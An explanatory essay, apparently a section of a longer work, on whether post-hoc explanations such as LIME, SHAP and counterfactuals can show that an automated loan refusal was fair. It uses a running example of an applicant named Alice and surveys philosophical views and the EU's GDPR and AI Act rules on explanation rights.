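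The explanation may not be a faithful account of why the language model wrote the program. If the model sees Alice's ZIP code first, it can write a threshold of $45,000 for her and $38,000 for someone in another ZIP code, and neither program will mention an address. To prevent this, the bank could have the model write one program before it sees any applications, commit to that program, and run it for everyone. The language model would then play no part in individual decisions, and the bank would have to explain only the program.

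### Behaviour and internal process

Queries, samples and solver proofs can show how a model's decisions depend on its inputs, but not how the model reaches those decisions. Suppose one network checks Alice's ZIP code against a list, while another uses it to estimate the ethnic make-up of her neighbourhood and decides based on that estimate. If the two networks make the same decision on every possible application, no query can distinguish them, and any guarantee about one's behaviour also holds for the other.

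The difference hardly matters to Alice if she wants to know whether a raise would help or whether her address counted against her, but it would matter to an examiner who wanted to know whether the model had learned to infer ethnicity. The examiner would need the model's weights. They would have to find the part of the network that seems to hold the ethnicity estimate, change its value while the model runs, and see whether the decision changes.

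A commitment to the weights helps here because it fixes the network's internal workings as well as its decisions. The bank could prove to Alice, without revealing the weights, that changing a certain internal value would have reversed its decision to refuse her. But the proof could not confirm that this value represents ethnicity, so she would have to trust someone else's judgement on that.

Language models' written reasons are often claims about internal process. If the model at Alice's bank writes "I refused this application because the income is too low", no set of queries can show whether that describes its computation. Queries can test a related claim about behaviour, such as that moving her address across the river would change the model's refusal rate by at most two percentage points. If the bank had to attach that claim to its letters, with a sampled certificate for the committed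 model and its full instructions, it could not send Alice a letter giving her income as the only reason.

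## Who accepts post-hoc explanations as evidence, and who rejects them?

Few providers offer guarantees like these, so most people who receive a post-hoc explanation have to decide how much to trust it without such a guarantee. Researchers and philosophers give very different advice, partly because they have different recipients in mind. An engineer who wants to know whether a model works doesn't need the same things from an explanation as a customer who wants to contest the model's decision.

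### Approximations that expose bad models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that explanations let people apply what they already know about a subject. A doctor who learns that a model based its flu diagnosis on a patient's sneezing and headache can judge whether those are good grounds. For this purpose, the explanation only has to match the model for patients like this one, since no short explanation could match a complex model everywhere.

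Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin first tested LIME on product-review classifiers simple enough that the words behind each prediction were known. The classifiers used at most ten words for any prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. To test whether explanations help people spot a bad model, they also trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow that it had labelled a wolf.

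| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who suggested that it used snow | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

In another trial, people without expertise in machine learning compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first scored 94.0% on held-out messages from its original dataset but only 57.3% on new websites, because it relied on details such as words in the message headers. The second scored 88.6% on the held-out messages and 69.0% on the websites. Anyone who went by held-out accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier, but people who read the explanations were good at choosing the better one.

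This is good evidence that explanations can be informative, especially since the students' trust fell when it should have. But the people in these trials each saw several explanations, from researchers who wanted them to find the flaw, whereas Alice has only one letter, from a bank that would prefer she not find one.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, offer a mathematical reason to trust an approximation. They start from the idea that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler stand-in. They consider stand-ins that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and set three conditions:

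- **Local accuracy:** the numbers, together with the baseline, add up to the model's output for this input.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, the feature's number does not fall.

They prove that only the Shapley value meets all three. This seems to answer the complaint that attributions are arbitrary, but, as Lundberg and Lee make clear, the result holds for a given way of representing absent features, which the bank still has to choose. Suppose it fills the gaps with the details of one approved applicant:

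| Approved applicant used for comparison | Income's share of the refusal | Address's share |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $95,000, lives on Alice's street | 100% | 0% |
| Earns $40,000, lives across the river | 0% | 100% |
| Earns $95,000, lives across the river | 50% | 50% |

Each row is the unique solution for its comparison, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one comparison to another.

### Evidence that a refusal was fair

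Bank of America refused a credit card to Joseph, a Californian with an excellent credit score of 820. The bank's letter cited a different score from a company called SageStream, which could not satisfactorily explain to him how it had calculated that score. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) uses the case to argue that people in Joseph's position need evidence about whether the decision was fair, but don't need an account of how the model works.

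Leben appeals to liberal egalitarianism, which holds that a lender may treat two people differently only because of things they could plausibly control. On this view, two kinds of counterfactual count as evidence of fairness. Positive evidence shows that a change within the applicant's control would have led to approval, and is stronger the easier that change is. "You would have been approved if you had paid off $2,000 of debt" is stronger evidence than the same sentence with $5,000, and much stronger than one that also requires a new career. Negative evidence shows that changing an irrelevant attribute, such as sex, would have made no difference.

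Alice's bank does badly on this test. Its best positive evidence is that she would have been approved with an income of $90,001, more than twice what she earns. It has no negative evidence about her address, because the model would have approved her if she lived across the river. A bank that had to give both kinds of evidence truthfully could not cite only "income insufficient".

Leben does not defend all post-hoc explanations. In Leben's view, LIME and SHAP may help engineers understand a model, but they don't justify its decisions to the people affected, because a list of feature contributions doesn't tell them what would have changed the outcome. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues supports that judgement.

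Some philosophers object that nobody can change a person's race and leave everything else the same, since race is tied to where people live, what they earn and much else. Leben agrees, but replies that the test varies the features that most closely predict race, which for Alice's bank would be ZIP codes. If varying them does not affect the decision, they probably played no significant part in it.

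Other researchers doubt that explanations can show fairness at all. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023) notes that critics have challenged the assumed link between the two because the evidence is inconclusive and the terminology inconsistent. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey preprint, call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model treats groups by the same criteria. They imagine two applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. They require the explanation *E* to follow the same distribution for groups *a* and *b* once the relevant facts *x* are fixed:

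*P(E | x, a)* = *P(E | x, b)*

They argue that nobody can establish this from observed data without assumptions about what causes what. The condition also has a gap, since a bank that gave every applicant the same stock explanation would satisfy it.

Their argument is about certification, which is more than Leben asks of an explanation. Counterfactuals may never be enough to certify that a bank's model is fair, however many there are, but a single true one about Alice's address would be strong evidence that the model treated her unfairly.

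Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, give a more qualified defence. They accept that explanations can help people find bias, but object that existing research pays too little attention to where the bias comes from. If Alice learned that her address had counted against her, she would still not know whether the model had introduced an unfair penalty or had picked up a real difference in default rates caused by past discrimination, and these problems call for different remedies.

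### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends LIME against the charge that it only rationalises a model's decisions. He quotes Babic and colleagues, who warned in 2021 that such explanations produce "ersatz understanding". He reconstructs their objection as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the model.
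2. It sometimes gives a different answer from the model.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably provides no significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two and rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not attract one another. A well-known model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Scientists know these assumptions are false but still learn from the models.

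He finds three benefits of such idealisations in LIME. It simplifies by using a linear formula, which a person can follow. It sets the weights of unimportant features to zero, which shows that they make little difference. And it isolates the pattern that interests the user, for instance by considering small changes to an application, which an applicant is more likely to be able to make.

Physicists know the conditions under which the gas law is roughly accurate and can check it by measuring the pressure of a gas, but Alice doesn't know where the bank's linear formula stops working and can't compare it with the model. Fleisher says we should judge explanations as we judge scientific models, by criteria such as predictive success. He concedes that explanation methods often disagree, that people can manipulate some of them, and that successful uses may be rare now. He also holds that an applicant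 who is told her income was too low has a right to a true reason. His argument shows that research on explanations like LIME's is not misguided in principle, but it doesn't show that the letter Alice received is accurate.

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) asks how to distinguish an acceptable idealisation from a deceptive one. The gas law is false but acceptable, so falsehood alone doesn't make an idealisation deceptive. *SIDEs* contrasts that law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Its makers later removed this simplification because it shifted too much blame from motorways to farms. LIME similarly shifts blame from Alice's address to her income when it samples only addresses on her side of the river.

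### Replacing the black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models that people can understand directly, such as scorecards. In her view, attempts to explain black boxes are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm. Sullivan reports her claim that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". Her reasoning is that if a simple explanation always gave the same answer as the model, the lender could replace the model with the explanation. If it sometimes gives a different answer, it is wrong about some applicants, and Alice cannot tell whether she is one of them.

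The dilemma applies most strongly to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A statement about a single case can be exactly true without being able to replace the model. "You would have been refused at $45,000 too" is accurate about the registered model, but the bank could not use it to make its lending decisions. Such a statement can still leave out the most important fact, so Rudin's worry about misleading explanations applies even where the dilemma does not.

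Rudin's proposal also depends on how much accuracy a lender would lose. According to Fleisher, she argues that simple models are about as accurate as neural networks for many purposes, while many developers see a clear advantage for neural networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation. For a loan application with 20 entries, a simple model would probably be about as accurate. Bordt and colleagues also recommend simple models where society will not tolerate any discretion. They expect these models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this against a provider with something to hide.

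In medicine, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam were similarly negative in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Even if nobody is dishonest, a heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a model without showing what about that part mattered, and a doctor may assume it was a sign of disease. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather have hospitals test a model thoroughly on patients than rely on an explanation of each diagnosis.

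### When the provider has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues distinguish two settings for explanations. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing. Engineers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get, and so, to a degree, do doctors working with a company on a diagnostic tool. In an adversarial setting, the provider and recipient have conflicting interests, as when a bank explains its decision to an applicant it has refused.

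They trace the hope that explanations build trust to an analogy with human experts. We come to trust an adviser whose explanations repeatedly hold up, and an adviser who wants to keep our trust has a reason to be honest. This depends on a long relationship in which we can test what we are told, but Alice deals with the bank only once and cannot test its letter.

Even an honest provider can only explain a prediction using what is in the data. If a model predicts a disease from age and blood pressure, the explanation may point to the patient's age when the real cause was smoking, which nobody recorded. Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, even within its own data. Feature attributions and counterfactuals each describe some aspect of the model, and no fact about the model determines which aspect counts as the explanation.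 They compare choosing between two attributions to choosing between two ways of clustering data, where neither need be more correct.

In their experiments on the German Credit dataset, a typical black-box model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant. When they generated counterfactuals for one type of model, fewer than half also held for another type that had made the same decision. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) with a similarly low error had none.

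They conclude that post-hoc explanations are of very limited use in adversarial settings, because a provider can exploit this leeway without forging anything. They argue separately that an examiner who can query the model doesn't need the explanations.

Underdetermination is a bigger problem for some explanations than for others. It invalidates a letter's claim to give *the* reason for a refusal. But each of the 100 counterfactuals is still either true or false, and Alice learns something from any that she can verify. She can't draw conclusions from what the bank leaves out, though. If it shows her only one counterfactual and that one doesn't mention her address, she has no reason to think that her address didn't matter.

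The same method can also be used in different settings. The bank's engineers might run LIME to debug the model, and its complaints department might send Alice the same output. A regulator can make the two settings more alike by penalising false reasons, since the bank then has something to lose by sending one.

### Explanations as hypotheses

Much of this fits a middle view, in which a post-hoc explanation is a hypothesis about the model. How much weight it deserves depends on the claim, what the provider stands to gain and which checks the explanation has passed.

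A rough calculation shows how these combine. Suppose Alice initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her address played no part in the refusal. She then receives a letter that mentions only her income.

- A provider with no stake in the matter would send such a letter 90% of the time if her address played no part and 20% of the time if it did. The odds that it played no part become 0.90 to 0.20, so she should be about 82% confident.
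- A bank that wants to avoid complaints would send it 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. She should then be only about 51% confident, almost exactly where she started.
- Now suppose an auditor runs a test that exposes 80% of letters that hide the effect of an address and never faults the others. If the bank's letter passes, the odds rise fivefold and her confidence goes up to about 84%.

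The test has this effect only if the auditor ran it on the model that refused her, and her proof of the model's identity can show that.

This view fits both the students who learned from LIME and the critics who would ignore a bank's letter. It also fits language models, since METR found that when a model had to write out its working, its chain of thought was much more informative than a blanket verdict on faithfulness would suggest. The view's weakness is that Alice has to supply numbers she doesn't have, such as how often banks like hers send misleading letters. A company that writes a harmless-looking letter gains most from customers who underestimate that rate.

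### Purposes, standards and the burden of proof

Some of these writers disagree less than they seem to, because they want explanations for different purposes. Ribeiro and colleagues want to catch bad models before anyone uses them, and Fleisher wants people to understand how a model behaves. Zerilli (2022) observes that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified, which is also Leben's concern. An explanation can help catch a bad model without helping anyone assess whether a decision is justified. A LIME output is useful to an engineer if it leads them to look for a problem, even if half its numbers are inaccurate, but an applicant who relies on the same numbers may drop a valid complaint.

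They also apply different standards of evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues' trials of LIME measured whether people judged models better on average. Rudin objects that good average results do not protect the applicants whose explanations are wrong. Popoola and Sheppard ask whether explanations can certify a model, while Leben asks only for evidence that bears on one decision. A method could therefore meet Ribeiro and colleagues' standard and fail all the others, even if everyone correctly understands how it works.

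The remaining disagreement is about who should have to prove what. Leben argues that because credit gives people access to things everyone needs, such as housing, a lender that refuses it must show that the refusal was justified. Once it has done so, it does not also owe the applicant advice on how to succeed next time. US discrimination law puts the first burden on the person alleging discrimination. In 2019, a federal appeals court confirmed that this person must show that somebody "similarly situated" received better treatment before the company has to explain its decision, though the court admitted that the phrase is vague.

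Rudin would in effect make the lender justify using a black box. Fleisher asks critics to show that post-hoc methods cannot work in principle, which is fair if the critics want researchers to stop developing such methods. The same demand is much less fair as a rule for loan letters, because only the bank has the model.

### What EU law entitles an applicant to

If Alice lives in Vienna, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about her by purely automated means. The regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding in the way the articles are. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody could say with authority whether the right to information amounted to a right to an explanation, and they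 expected that the Court of Justice would have to decide.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, which concerned an Austrian customer and Dun & Bradstreet, that the person affected can require an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

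The explanation must describe what the company actually did, so a bank that sends Alice a false one breaks the law. But the judgment does not require the bank to attach proof or have an outsider check the explanation before she receives it. The authority or court that examines a trade-secret claim may see enough to notice a false explanation, and Alice can ask the authority to investigate. Both checks come after the fact, and a plausible explanation may never prompt either.

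Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives people a second right, to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a significant decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation must have based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, which include most credit-scoring systems, and the person must consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not purely automated, so it could help Alice if a loan officer had based the decision on the model's score. It applies only where EU law does not already give her such a right.

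Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one can argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on the Act's rules about which systems count as high-risk, and if those rules apply only from December 2027, the right would have little effect before then. It is safer for Alice to rely on the later date.

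Article 86 also doesn't require anyone to verify the explanation. A vague or selective explanation may fail to be "clear and meaningful", and an authority can investigate it using the technical records that the Act requires for high-risk systems. Both laws allow the bank to extend the proof on Alice's phone to cover the explanation as well as the model, but neither requires it.
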